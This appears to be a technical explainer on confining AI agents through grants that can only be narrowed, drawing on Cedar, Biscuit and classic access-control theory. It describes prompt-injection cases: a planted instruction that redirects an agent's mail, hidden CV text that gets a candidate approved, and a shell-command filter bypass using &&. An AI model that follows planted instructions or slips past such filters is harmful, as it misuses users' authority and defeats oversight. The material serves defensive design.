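# Least-privilege confinement of AI agents with typed grants that can only be narrowed, using Cedar and Biscuit

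## Agents, authority and the security ideas behind confinement

Least-privilege confinement gives an AI agent only the authority its task requires and enforces that limit with software outside the language model. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses tool calls and reads their results. A tool call is a request to run a named function with typed arguments, and agents use these calls to send mail, edit files and spend money. An agent's grant records which effects the agent may cause and under what conditions. The user or organisation issues the first grant, called the root grant. If changing a grant or passing it on can only narrow it, meaning that the new grant permits the same or less, then neither a malicious instruction nor a long chain of sub-agents can add to what the root grant allowed.

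Two existing tools suit this purpose: Cedar, a language for writing access policies, and Biscuit, a signed token that carries permissions from one program to another. The ideas behind them come mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, when users who had no reason to trust each other began to share large computers.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A developer gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name and argument types, and a user states a task. The model then emits a structured request, for example `send_mail(to="alice", attachment="summary")`. An ordinary program runs the requested function and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses the updated conversation to produce its next request, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The surrounding program also holds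 the passwords and keys. Confinement depends on other software being able to inspect each call, and refuse it, before the program runs it.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in data that an agent reads in order to redirect its actions. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a summary to Alice, and one of the documents the agent reads contains the words "also copy finance-bob". The model receives the request and the document as one stretch of text. If it follows the planted words, it emits a second, well-formed call that mails the summary to Bob. The mail server checks whether the agent has permission to send mail, and it does, because the user granted it. The attacker can therefore misuse the user's permission without stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail server.

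The name recalls SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models offer no such separation, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, thinks developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection. Developers can filter out suspicious text, or train models to prioritize real instructions over data that resembles them. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

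Limiting an agent's authority reduces what an attacker gains by redirecting the model, but doesn't make the model harder to redirect. It also can't prevent attacks that use only the authority the agent needs for its job. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a screening system to approve the candidate. If the system's job is to approve candidates, its grant has to include approval, and the attacker needs no other authority.

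### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it makes misuse of a privilege quicker to investigate because fewer programs could have been responsible. The paper illustrates divided authority with an airline whose reservations clerks can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to someone more senior.

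Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". An agent's mail tool may check every recipient, but if the agent can also run shell commands, it can send the same message with a one-line script and no check. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn about saving the result of a check and reusing it to gain speed, because the saved result is wrong if the authority has changed in the meantime. An agent could act on such an outdated result whenever a user withdraws a permission halfway through a task.

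A third principle from their list, fail-safe defaults, explains why a grant lists what an agent may do instead of what it may not. If an allow-list is missing an entry, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains. A block-list that forbids `delete_file` but omits `empty_folder` appears to work until an attacker finds the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the eight principles as warnings that a design deserves a careful second look if it breaks one, not as absolute rules.

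### Capabilities and ambient authority

One can draw a protection system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions in the cells. An access control list stores one column, so each file carries the names of those who may use it. A capability system stores the table by row, so each program holds a list of the things it may use. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", which proves that whoever presents it may have access to the object named on it. A capability to read `q3.txt` lets a program read that file but not write to it. In stricter systems, a program without a capability for `q4.txt` cannot even refer to that file, because the capability is both the file's name and the permission to use it.

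By the mid-1960s, designers of time-sharing systems had given each running computation a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object and stated the permitted actions, such as reading or executing. A computation could start another one beneath it and pass down capabilities from its own list, with the same rights or fewer, but it could not pass down anything that its list did not already imply. This was an early form of the rule that grants can only be narrowed.

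Miller, Yee and Shapiro complain in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the word "capability" has since come to cover rather different things. In most capability operating systems, the kernel keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data, and a program can pass one only to a program it can already reach. By contrast, the holder of a signed certificate can copy it and give it to anyone. Biscuit tokens are also signed data, so a stolen copy works as well as the original unless something else ties the token to its rightful holder.

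Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name and presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user's account the program runs under.

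Agents tend to have a great deal of ambient authority. Many connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models, and an agent connected to several tool servers can do everything they allow. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) describes an agent connected to files, a database, email and a shell, where an instruction planted in an email can trigger a shell command. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in confinement in any of them. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. The MCP specification did somewhat better because it ties each token to one server, but it doesn't require authority to shrink when one agent passes it to another. Both authors work for a company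 that sells such controls, but anyone can check the finding against the frameworks' code, and they report that a separate group found much the same in an overlapping set of frameworks.

Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegation scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with a token narrowed to its sub-task. Both figures follow almost directly from how the simulation was set up, so they illustrate the difference well but are weak evidence about real deployments. In real deployments too, though, the number of actions reachable with a shared credential grows with every tool an organisation adds, while the number reachable with a narrowed token depends only on the task.

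### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and the operators let it write to any file there so that it could record statistics in one of them. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

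Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who licensed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. Refusing all output to SYSX would block any user with a legitimate reason to write there. If the compiler refused only the billing file by name, someone would have to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The rules for opening a file at Tymshare grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the user gives it a ticket for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write output there.

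In the mailed summary example, the agent corresponds to the compiler, the permission to send mail to the licence, and the author of the planted sentence to the user who typed the name of the billing file. This similarity is why the NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection as an attack on an "inherently confusable deputy". But The Record reports that, according to the NCSC's guidance, the traditional fixes do not carry over to language models. The difference is that Hardy's compiler was correct code, and once it had two tickets it would reliably use each for its proper purpose. An agent that holds one ticket for mailing Alice and another for mailing Bob may use the wrong one, because the planted text can influence which one the model picks. The remaining defence is to ensure that the agent never receives the ticket for Bob.

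### The reference monitor and the confinement problem

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer, assuming that some of them were hostile and could run their own programs. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

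Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system running on a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the monitor did not always run. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it was too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A language model that checks its own tool calls fails in a similar way, because it is far too large to analyse and an attacker can write into its input. An agent's monitor therefore has to be a separate, much smaller program between the model and its tools.

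A monitor controls which actions a program takes, but preventing the program from leaking data is harder. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) was the first paper to discuss this problem at length. It considers a customer who runs a service that somebody else wrote, gives it private data, and wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the service's owner. The service could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or encode a few bits in the amount of its bill. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while another program measures the slowdown and decodes the message. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all".

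Lampson proposed that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. The same applies to an agent that recruits sub-agents. He had less to offer against covert channels. One can force the program's use of the machine into a fixed pattern, though this has drawbacks, or accept a slow leak and try to limit its rate. With agents, even the order of two permitted calls could carry one bit to an observer. Wei and Xiong exclude covert channels from what their model guarantees, and these channels remain a limit on what grants can do. Confining an agent by a grant is therefore weaker than the confinement Lampson wanted, because it bounds only the effects that the monitor can recognise.

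### Why agents strain these ideas

According to Wei and Xiong, access control rested for sixty years on the assumption that trusted code determines the set of requests. A payroll program opens the same few files every month, so its developers can list them in advance. An agent composes its requests as it runs, partly from text that strangers wrote.

Anderson assumed a hostile user who could run any program, and Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", so the mechanisms for checking requests never relied on users or programs being well behaved. But decisions about what to permit did rely on good behavior, because operating systems mostly gave a program all the rights of the person who ran it. That is tolerable when the program does one known job, but an agent can do harm without exceeding its user's rights.

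Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because the permissions an agent needs depend on a plan it has not yet made. Wei and Xiong compare two ways an agent can draft a report: working from approved records on the user's own machine, or sending the same records to an outside analysis service. Even a grant limited to exactly what the second plan needs is excessive, because the task does not require disclosing the records. Complete mediation is also harder. Checking every call to `mail.send` is of little use if the permission does not state which mail may go to whom. Limiting each agent also does not limit the task as a whole, since two sub-agents with permission for one purchase each can make two purchases.

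Wei and Xiong's remedy is to write the grant before the agent starts and to define it by effects, meaning what the agent may read, change and spend, and what it may disclose to whom. In the summary example, the grant permits disclosure to Alice. Mailing Bob is outside the grant, so the monitor refuses the call, whatever the document said. Dantuluri and Sundi's corresponding test for a whole system is that an attacker who fully controls the model's output should still be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to the agent.

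### Two tools from logic

Two kinds of program do much of the reasoning about grants. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a logical formula with unknowns in it and searches for values that make the formula true. Suppose an old rule lets an agent spend up to 50 dollars and a new one lets it spend up to 80. The following formula asks for a payment that the new rule permits and the old one does not:

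```
amount <= 80  and  not (amount <= 50)
```

The solver might return `amount = 60`, which shows that the new rule adds authority. If the new limit were 40, the solver would report that no such amount exists. That result covers every possible payment, not only those someone thought to include in a test suite. Solvers can run out of time on some formulas, so a simple policy language helps.

Datalog is a small logic language made of facts and rules. Here are two facts and a rule, where capital letters stand for unknowns:

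```
member("dana", "finance")
shared("q3_report", "finance")

may_read(P, D)  if  member(P, G) and shared(D, G)
```

A Datalog program derives a new fact from these, `may_read("dana", "q3_report")`. It keeps applying the rules until they produce no new facts. In the basic language, rules can only recombine existing names, so with a finite set of facts the process always stops and every question gets a definite answer. This matters for an access check because the program waiting for the result might otherwise wait forever.

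### How the parts fit together

The grant defines what the agent may do, and the monitor checks each tool call against it before the call runs. Cedar, a policy language developed by Amazon Web Services, is one way to write the grant. Because Cedar is deliberately simple, an SMT solver can compare two policies and find any call that only the newer one permits. The system can therefore reject any change during a task that does not narrow the policy.

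Biscuit is designed for passing authority between computers, for example from an agent to a sub-agent that runs on somebody else's machine. A Biscuit token consists of signed sections called blocks, with conditions written in Datalog. The first block grants rights and later blocks restrict them. As with macaroons, an older kind of token, any holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The service that receives the token checks the signatures and conditions without trusting the agents that handled it.

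Separate groups developed these parts for ordinary software, and neither Cedar nor Biscuit comes with a monitor for agents. Researchers have built monitors such as Progent and FORGE (called PCAS until October 2026) with their own policy languages. Anyone who wants a Cedar policy and a Biscuit token to govern the same tool call has to connect the two and make sure both describe the call in the same terms.

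## Describing what an agent may do: typed grants and effects

Suppose a business owner asks a bookkeeping agent to settle the month's invoices. The agent may read files under `/invoices/`, email alice or bob, and pay approved suppliers up to 500 in total. It passes part of the work to a sub-agent, which may read only `/invoices/2026/` and email only alice. An attacker has planted instructions in one of the invoices. How much damage the attacker can do depends on how precisely the owner's software can express these limits.

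*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant from authority and from a permission. Authority is the range of resources someone may access and effects they may produce, and a permission is a single rule that allows one operation. The owner has authority over all the company's files and accounts, but the grant should cover only the part of that authority that the invoices require.

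### From credentials to effects

The coarsest way to grant the agent access is to give it the owner's password. The planted text can then make the agent do anything the owner can, such as read the payroll, empty the mailbox or pay any account.

OAuth is a common standard for letting one program act on a user's account with another. Instead of the user's password, the program gets a token that carries scopes, which are names for broad kinds of access. An agent with the scopes `files.read`, `mail.send` and `payments.create` cannot delete files or change the password, but it can still read the payroll, mail it to a stranger and pay the attacker. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to scopes covering an operator, such as "send", without its operands, such as what to send and to whom. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a scope like `files.read` leaves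 out the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, the number of calls and an expiry when the task ends. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details about a particular transaction, but someone still has to work out which details "settle the invoices" implies.

A list of permitted tools can be more specific than a scope. If the payment service offers both `pay_supplier` and `add_supplier`, the owner can allow only the first, so the attacker can't register a new supplier. The attacker still controls the arguments to `pay_supplier`. The program that runs the tools also has to enforce the list, because leaving a tool's description out of the model's prompt doesn't stop the model from emitting its name. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for agents, therefore keeps the tools a model can see separate from the operations it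 may perform.

The next refinement is to attach conditions to the arguments:

```
read_file(path)               if path is under /invoices/
send_mail(to, body)           if to is alice or bob
pay_supplier(payee, amount)   if payee is approved and amount <= 500
```

These rules stop the agent from reading the payroll, mailing strangers and paying unknown accounts. They don't stop two payments of 400, because each is under the limit. They also rely on a tool's arguments to show what the tool will do, and often the arguments don't. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tool described as converting a "local PDF file" to text that actually uploads the file to an outside service. A call with a path under `/invoices/` meets the path condition but still sends the invoice outside the company.

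Conditions on arguments are weakest when the argument is a program. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a fault that appeared in March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a shell command joined several commands with `&&`, the software compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands. Even without that fault, a rule that matches shell commands misses a one-line Python script that opens a forbidden file.

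A grant over effects specifies the permitted consequences directly. The PDF upload and an email to a stranger both disclose an invoice to an outsider. A grant that permits disclosure only to alice and bob excludes both, as well as the same disclosure by any tool the owner installs next month. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) similarly labels tools with effects such as WRITE, for changes that someone can correct later, so that a single rule (read the current state before changing it) covers both moving a calendar event and changing a shop's delivery address. The model receives the rules in its prompt and a checker scores whether it obeyed them, so the result is evidence for the vocabulary but not for enforcement.

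Even with a perfect description of effects, the attacker can still control any choice the owner left to the agent. The planted text could make the agent send invoices to bob when only alice needs them, or pay an approved supplier 500 that it isn't owed.

### The grant as a record

Wei and Xiong turn this idea into a formal model called AGAC, for "Agentic Access Control". An effect in AGAC has four parts: an action, a resource, an optional set of recipients and an optional magnitude. Mailing the May invoice to alice, for example, has the effect `(disclose, /invoices/2026/may.pdf, {alice})`. A grant has eight parts:

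```
γ = ⟨issuer, subject, task, C, O, X, Δ, version⟩
```

The issuer gives the grant, the subject receives it, and the task is its purpose. Wei and Xiong illustrate the other parts with an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarize the third quarter's expenses and send the summary to the user's manager.

- `C`, the capability set, contains the permitted effects: reading that quarter's receipts and disclosing the summary to Alice.
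- `O`, the obligations, are facts that must hold before the agent releases anything. Here the manager has to approve the summary.
- `X`, the context constraints, state which sources may settle a detail that the grant leaves open. The staff directory may settle who the manager is, but a receipt may not.
- `Δ`, the validity conditions, limit the grant to 24 hours, to the user's own device and to one level of delegation. Budgets and limits on the number of uses also belong here.
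- The version number lets the issuer revoke a grant. Once the issuer moves to the next version, the monitor refuses new actions under the old one.

The bookkeeping agent's grant is simpler:

```
issuer    the business owner
subject   the bookkeeping agent
task      settle the month's invoices
C         read      any file under /invoices/
          disclose  the contents of those files, to alice or bob
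          spend     with approved suppliers
O, X      none
Δ         total spent <= 500
version   1
```

Anyone writing the grant this way must decide what the emails may contain, which "may email alice or bob" leaves unstated. The sub-agent's grant keeps two of the three lines in `C` and narrows one to files under `/invoices/2026/` and the other to emails to alice. It has no line for spending, so it permits no payments.

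AGAC is a model on paper. Wei and Xiong propose six metrics, including the share of a grant that an agent uses, but report no measurements from a running system. Zhang's Agent libOS is a working prototype that keeps a similar record for each capability, listing its typed resource, rights, constraints, issuer, holder, optional expiry and use count, and delegation history. In 33 test tasks, Zhang counted no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases. These were the project's own tests, so they show that the prototype follows its rules in the cases its developer thought of.

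### What types add

A grant is typed if a schema fixes the fields of each action and the kind of value that each field holds. For payments, `amount` might be a whole number and `payee` an entry in the supplier register. Software can then reject a malformed policy before any agent runs under it, as Cedar does with its own schemas. Without types, a misspelt field may stop a rule that forbids something from ever applying, without anyone noticing. Comparisons can also go wrong. If the system stores amounts as text, it will usually compare them character by character, so "1000" comes before "500" and a payment of 1000 passes a limit of 500.

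File paths show why the type matters as much as the condition. The text `/invoices/../payroll/june.pdf` begins with `/invoices/`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it refers to a payroll file. In ELBA, the system Zhou and colleagues built, a program needs a value of type `Path` to open a file and can't supply text instead. A `Path` stands for permission to use one folder and everything below it. The operation that derives a narrower `Path` from a wider one first works out where the new path leads, including through any links, and fails if the result lies outside the original folder.

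Types also make two grants comparable. If both describe payments with the same `amount` field in the same currency, an SMT solver can compare their limits. The comparison has no definite answer if one grant is a paragraph of English. But a grant that matches the schema may not be sensible, since `amount <= 50000` is as well typed as `amount <= 500`.

Software also needs a common vocabulary when it translates a grant from one form to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send summary S to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that means only "may send mail". The mail service finds the credential genuine and would deliver to Bob as well. Each component works correctly, but the restriction is lost in the translation from policy to credential. For a translation to be faithful, Zhou and Zhang require that the policy permit every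 effect the credentials and checks allow, once that effect is restated in the policy's terms. Software can test this if both sides use a sufficiently simple logic, such as Datalog, and if the agent has no route around the checks.

### Effect contracts and the soundness theorem

A monitor receives calls, but the grant lists effects, so something has to connect the two. Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which are explicit descriptions of what a tool may access, send and change. Wei and Xiong make them a formal part of AGAC. For a call `c`, the contract `κ(c)` is a certified list of every effect that the call could have. It has to be an over-approximation, meaning that it may include effects that never happen but may not omit any that do:

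```
Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c)
```

`Effects(c)` is the set of effects that actually occur, and `⊆` means "is contained in". The monitor allows a call only if `κ(c) ⊆ C` and the call meets the grant's other conditions. If the contract for the PDF converter lists the upload, the monitor refuses the call, because `C` contains no disclosure to the converter's operator.

A contract can depend on a call's arguments. For example, the contract for `send_mail(to="alice", ...)` lists a disclosure to alice only, and the monitor allows it. If the mail service can certify only that `send_mail` discloses data to some recipient, the contract has to cover every recipient, and the monitor refuses even the mail to alice. The monitor also refuses any call to a tool that has no contract. Vague contracts can therefore block useful calls, but they don't make the system less safe.

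The soundness theorem states what the owner gets in return. Suppose that (i) `Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c)` for every call, and (ii) every effect passes a monitor that applies the test above. Then every effect that occurs is in `C`. The proof takes three lines:

1. Let `e` be an effect that occurs, and let `c` be the call that caused it. By (i), `e` is in `κ(c)`.
2. By (ii), the monitor checked `c` and allowed it, so `κ(c) ⊆ C`.
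3. Therefore `e` is in `C`.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the result holds even if an attacker has completely misled the model. The proof doesn't cover running totals. Two payments of 400 to approved suppliers are each in `C`, but together they exceed the limit of 500. Enforcing that limit requires a record of what the agent has already spent, which sub-agents may have to share.

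Assumption (ii) is complete mediation, which an organisation can work towards by closing off other routes to its tools. Assumption (i) is weaker because an organisation can inspect its own tools but depends on a third-party operator's account of what its service does. Wei and Xiong concede that contracts for such services are "assembled, not proven", from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour. If a contract omits an effect, the monitor keeps approving calls with no sign that anything is wrong.

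Shi and colleagues give some idea of how often this might happen. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. The method was correct for 96.75% of a test set of 400 real tools. They found 1,907 tools whose description and code disagreed, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Many of these disagreements don't affect the theorem, because a tool that does less than its description promises still satisfies `Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c)`. But about a quarter, some 470 tools, had undeclared side effects, which violate assumption (i). One tool, described as echoing a message, also appended a secret key to its reply. Signed contracts might be more accurate than these informal, uncertified descriptions, but many of the errors probably came from neglect, such as not updating documentation, which a signature doesn't prevent.

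Contracts can also go out of date. A tool may start forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same. Wei and Xiong address this with a registry in which the service's operator, or an auditor the operator authorises, signs each contract for one version of the service. The monitor rejects the contract if the service reports a different version, and a public log exposes any signer who gives different contracts to different customers. But the service reports its own version number, so a dishonest operator could change the service's behaviour and keep the number.

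### Effects in a programming language

Several research groups have put effects into the type system of a programming language. The agent writes a short program instead of making one call at a time. Before the program runs, a compiler checks which effects it could have.

ELBA uses Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows whether it can do anything besides compute a result. The developer states the type the agent's program must have. If that type is a plain integer, the compiler rejects a program that deletes files and then returns an integer, and the model receives the error and tries again. Developers can define narrower types that allow only particular operations. An agent may start a sub-agent with a stricter type than its own but never a looser one, because the sub-agent's program is part of the parent's and must fit the parent's type.

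*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that uses an experimental feature of the programming language Scala. With this feature, a function's type lists the capabilities the function can use. For example, a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes text, returns nothing and may use the file `f`. TACIT wraps secret data in a container that accepts only functions whose type lists no capabilities. The agent's program can therefore count the words in a secret document, but the compiler rejects code that would write the document to a file or send it over the network.

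A third system, ETAS (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a new language that gives each tool and agent a list of permitted effects. For example, `![Repo.read]` marks an agent whose only permitted external operation is reading a code repository. *ETAS* proves that a program's operations always stay within its list, provided that every external operation goes through the host system. This result is close to the soundness theorem, except that the compiler works out the list from the program's code. The paper tests these checks on only ten scripted scenarios and six short programs, all of which behaved as expected.

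Unlike a runtime check, a compiler examines every path through a program, including those that a particular run never takes. It could establish that the bookkeeping sub-agent's program contains no payment, and it would reject a bad program before the first step. A runtime monitor might refuse the third of five calls when the first two have already taken effect. But the monitor has the actual values, while the compiler in these systems can't determine whether an invoice will come to 300 or 700, or where a file path will lead once the program has assembled it. All three systems therefore keep runtime checks as well. TACIT rejects file paths outside the permitted folder while the program runs, and ETAS has the host compare the concrete arguments with a grant before each external operation.

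ELBA's policies came from an existing Haskell library that labels data by its source and checks the labels at run time, while the types ensured that the agent's programs couldn't bypass the library. Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case for ELBA by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text. With policies on, all four models resisted all 735 attacks; with policies off, they resisted between 425 and 621. The policies also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the models completed, from between 494 and 558 out of 735 to between 294 and 351.

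In TACIT's own security tests, neither of two models leaked a secret in 131 trials when the container protected the data. Without that protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing typed programs did little harm to ordinary work. On customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with normal tool calls, and on programming tasks, the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

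Runtime policies in a separate language such as Cedar can set conditions on recipients and amounts, which make up most of the bookkeeping grant. Odersky and colleagues understate the value of these conditions when they argue that such policies "offer little more than access lists". Runtime policies also work with agents that make ordinary tool calls and never write a program. But Odersky and colleagues are right that a rule about individual calls can't require a whole stretch of computation to have no side effects.

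Types do not remove the theorem's weak assumption either. TACIT's guarantees do not cover external programs that the agent starts, and its compiler exempts library code that a programmer has marked as safe from its checks. If a programmer wraps the PDF converter in a function that declares no network access and marks it as safe, the agent's program passes every check, but the invoice still goes to the outside service.

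## What it means for one grant to be narrower than another

The bookkeeping sub-agent's grant is plainly narrower than its parent's. Other changes are harder to judge, such as an update that lowers the payment limit to 300 but adds a third email recipient, or one that rewrites a rule with two exceptions. Software that has to accept or refuse such changes needs an exact test.

### The permitted set

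The permitted set of a policy `P`, written `A(P)`, contains every concrete call that `P` allows. The notation comes from the monitor Progent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use it to sort every policy update into one of two kinds:

```
narrowing:   A(P') ⊆ A(P)
expansion:   A(P') ⊈ A(P)
```

Here `P'` is the new policy and `⊈` means "is not contained in". An update that permits even one new call is an expansion, and an unchanged policy counts as a narrowing. If a grant lists effects instead of calls, `A(P)` is a set of effects and the definitions stay the same.

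The parent's grant permits every call that the sub-agent's grant permits. Any file under `/invoices/2026/` is also under `/invoices/`, and alice is one of the parent's two recipients. The sub-agent's grant permits no payments.

Containment is a partial order. Every set contains itself, and if `A(P)` contains `A(Q)` and `A(Q)` contains `A(R)`, then `A(P)` contains `A(R)`. If two sets contain each other, they are equal, though the policies that define them may be worded differently.

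The order is only partial because some pairs of grants are incomparable. Suppose an update replaces bob with carol. The old grant permits mail to bob but not carol, and the new one permits mail to carol but not bob, so neither set of permitted calls contains the other. The update has to count as an expansion because it permits a call that the old grant did not. If the software accepted it because the number of recipients hadn't changed, an attacker could reach any address through a series of swaps. The update with the lower payment limit and the third recipient also counts as an expansion, because the lower limit doesn't make up for the new recipient.

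Comparing two policies can therefore give four results. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a tool for comparing Cedar policies, and *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists its results as equivalent, less permissive, more permissive and incomparable. A system that allows only narrowing should accept the first two and refuse the others. Accordingly, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines an increase as any proposal that isn't below the current grant, "including one merely incomparable". The informal overview in *Progent* describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls and every other update as a narrowing. That description would allow the swap from bob to carol, but the paper's formal definition and algorithm handle the case correctly.

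### AGAC's order on grants

AGAC, Wei and Xiong's formal model, compares two grants part by part instead of call by call. A grant `γ'` is at or below `γ` under these conditions:

```
γ' ≤ γ   if and only if   C' ⊆ C,   O ⊆ O',   X ⊆ X',   Δ' ⇒ Δ
```

The new grant may drop capabilities (`C`) but not add any. It must keep all the old obligations (`O`) and context constraints (`X`), and it may add more, because each one restricts the grant further. The new validity conditions (`Δ`) must imply the old ones, as "expires within one hour" implies "expires within 24 hours".

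If `γ'` passes this test, its permitted set is a subset of the permitted set of `γ`. Any effect that `γ'` permits is in `C'`, and therefore in `C`. The effect also satisfies every restriction in `γ'`, and these include or imply every restriction in `γ`. So `γ` permits it as well.

The converse is false, because a grant can permit strictly less than the owner's grant and still fail AGAC's test. Suppose the owner's grant says that a director must confirm each payment, and a sub-agent's grant leaves out both payments and the confirmation. The sub-agent's grant fails the test because it drops an obligation. The remedy is to copy the obligation into the new grant, even though it has no use there.

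The test also compares only what the grants list. In Wei and Xiong's expense example, the assistant asks another agent to review the finished summary and gives it a grant to read that summary but not to send anything, with the approval obligation attached. This counts as a narrowing only if the assistant's own grant lists reading the summary as well as the receipts. The order does not treat a summary as permitted just because it was made from permitted receipts.

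*DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a similar order with different fields: purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and remaining delegation depth. An orchestrating agent that may summarize confidential contracts and send results to the user or to internal systems can create a formatting agent that sends only to the user. If the orchestrating agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses before the formatting agent starts work. The remaining depth must decrease with each delegation, so every delegation chain eventually ends.

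Some of these comparisons need knowledge that isn't in the grants. Whether `contract.summarize/format` is a narrower purpose than `contract.summarize` depends on a hierarchy that someone has defined. In an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but software can determine this only if it has information identifying case 123 as a support record. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concedes that a general ordering by meaning "remains domain-specific". Sets of files, recipients and amounts are easier to compare than purposes, which is a reason to rely on them for the actual limits.

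### Why no chain can exceed the root grant

Let `P0` be the root grant, and let `P1`, `P2` and so on each narrow the grant before it. The claim is that `A(Pn) ⊆ A(P0)` for every `n`.

1. The claim holds for `n = 0`, because every set contains itself.
2. Suppose it holds for `n`. Any call in `A(Pn+1)` is in `A(Pn)`, because that step was a narrowing, and so it is in `A(P0)` by the supposition.
3. The claim therefore holds for `n + 1`, and by induction for a chain of any length.

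Wei and Xiong prove the same result for `≤` and call it "Delegation cannot amplify". *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) repeats the induction for agent skills that hand work to sub-skills. The mathematics is easy, and a deployment that fails will fail on one of the assumptions that connect these sets to real effects:

- Every grant in the chain is genuine. Wei and Xiong have the monitor verify signatures, so that an agent can't write itself a new root grant.
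- Every effect passes the monitor, and the effect contracts leave nothing out.
- Agents cannot alter the monitor or its stored grants.
- A single grant covers the whole of each call. Zhang and Zhang add this condition because an agent may hold several. If one grant lets it read the payroll and another lets it mail alice, a monitor that pools them would approve a call that mails alice the payroll.
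- Names keep their meaning from one step to the next. If "approved supplier" or `/invoices/` refers to something else further down the chain, comparing the two grants proves nothing.

The theorem limits individual effects but not the flow of information between them. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent could read a secret under one grant and send it in a permitted message under another.

### Three ways to guarantee narrowing

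The simplest method is to intersect the requested grant with the parent's, so that whatever the request contains, the result can't permit anything the parent doesn't. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a grant by its permitted resources, action types and data classes, plus a list of forbidden combinations of actions. To combine two grants, the system intersects the three permitted lists and takes the union of the forbidden ones. The order in which it combines several grants doesn't affect the result. Conditions that are hard to merge, such as two regular expressions, can be kept separate and the monitor tests both, but the grant then grows longer with each step.

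A drawback of intersection is that no request is ever refused. A sub-agent that asks to mail alice and carol receives a grant for alice alone, and may find out about the omission only when a call fails halfway through its task.

Another method compares the text of the two grants by fixed rules. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft standard, gives a rule for each type of constraint:

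- For a numeric range, the new bounds must lie within the old ones.
- For a path pattern that ends in `*`, the new pattern must also end in `*`, and the part before it must begin with the old prefix.
- For a list of permitted values, the new list must be a subset. For a list of excluded values it must be a superset.
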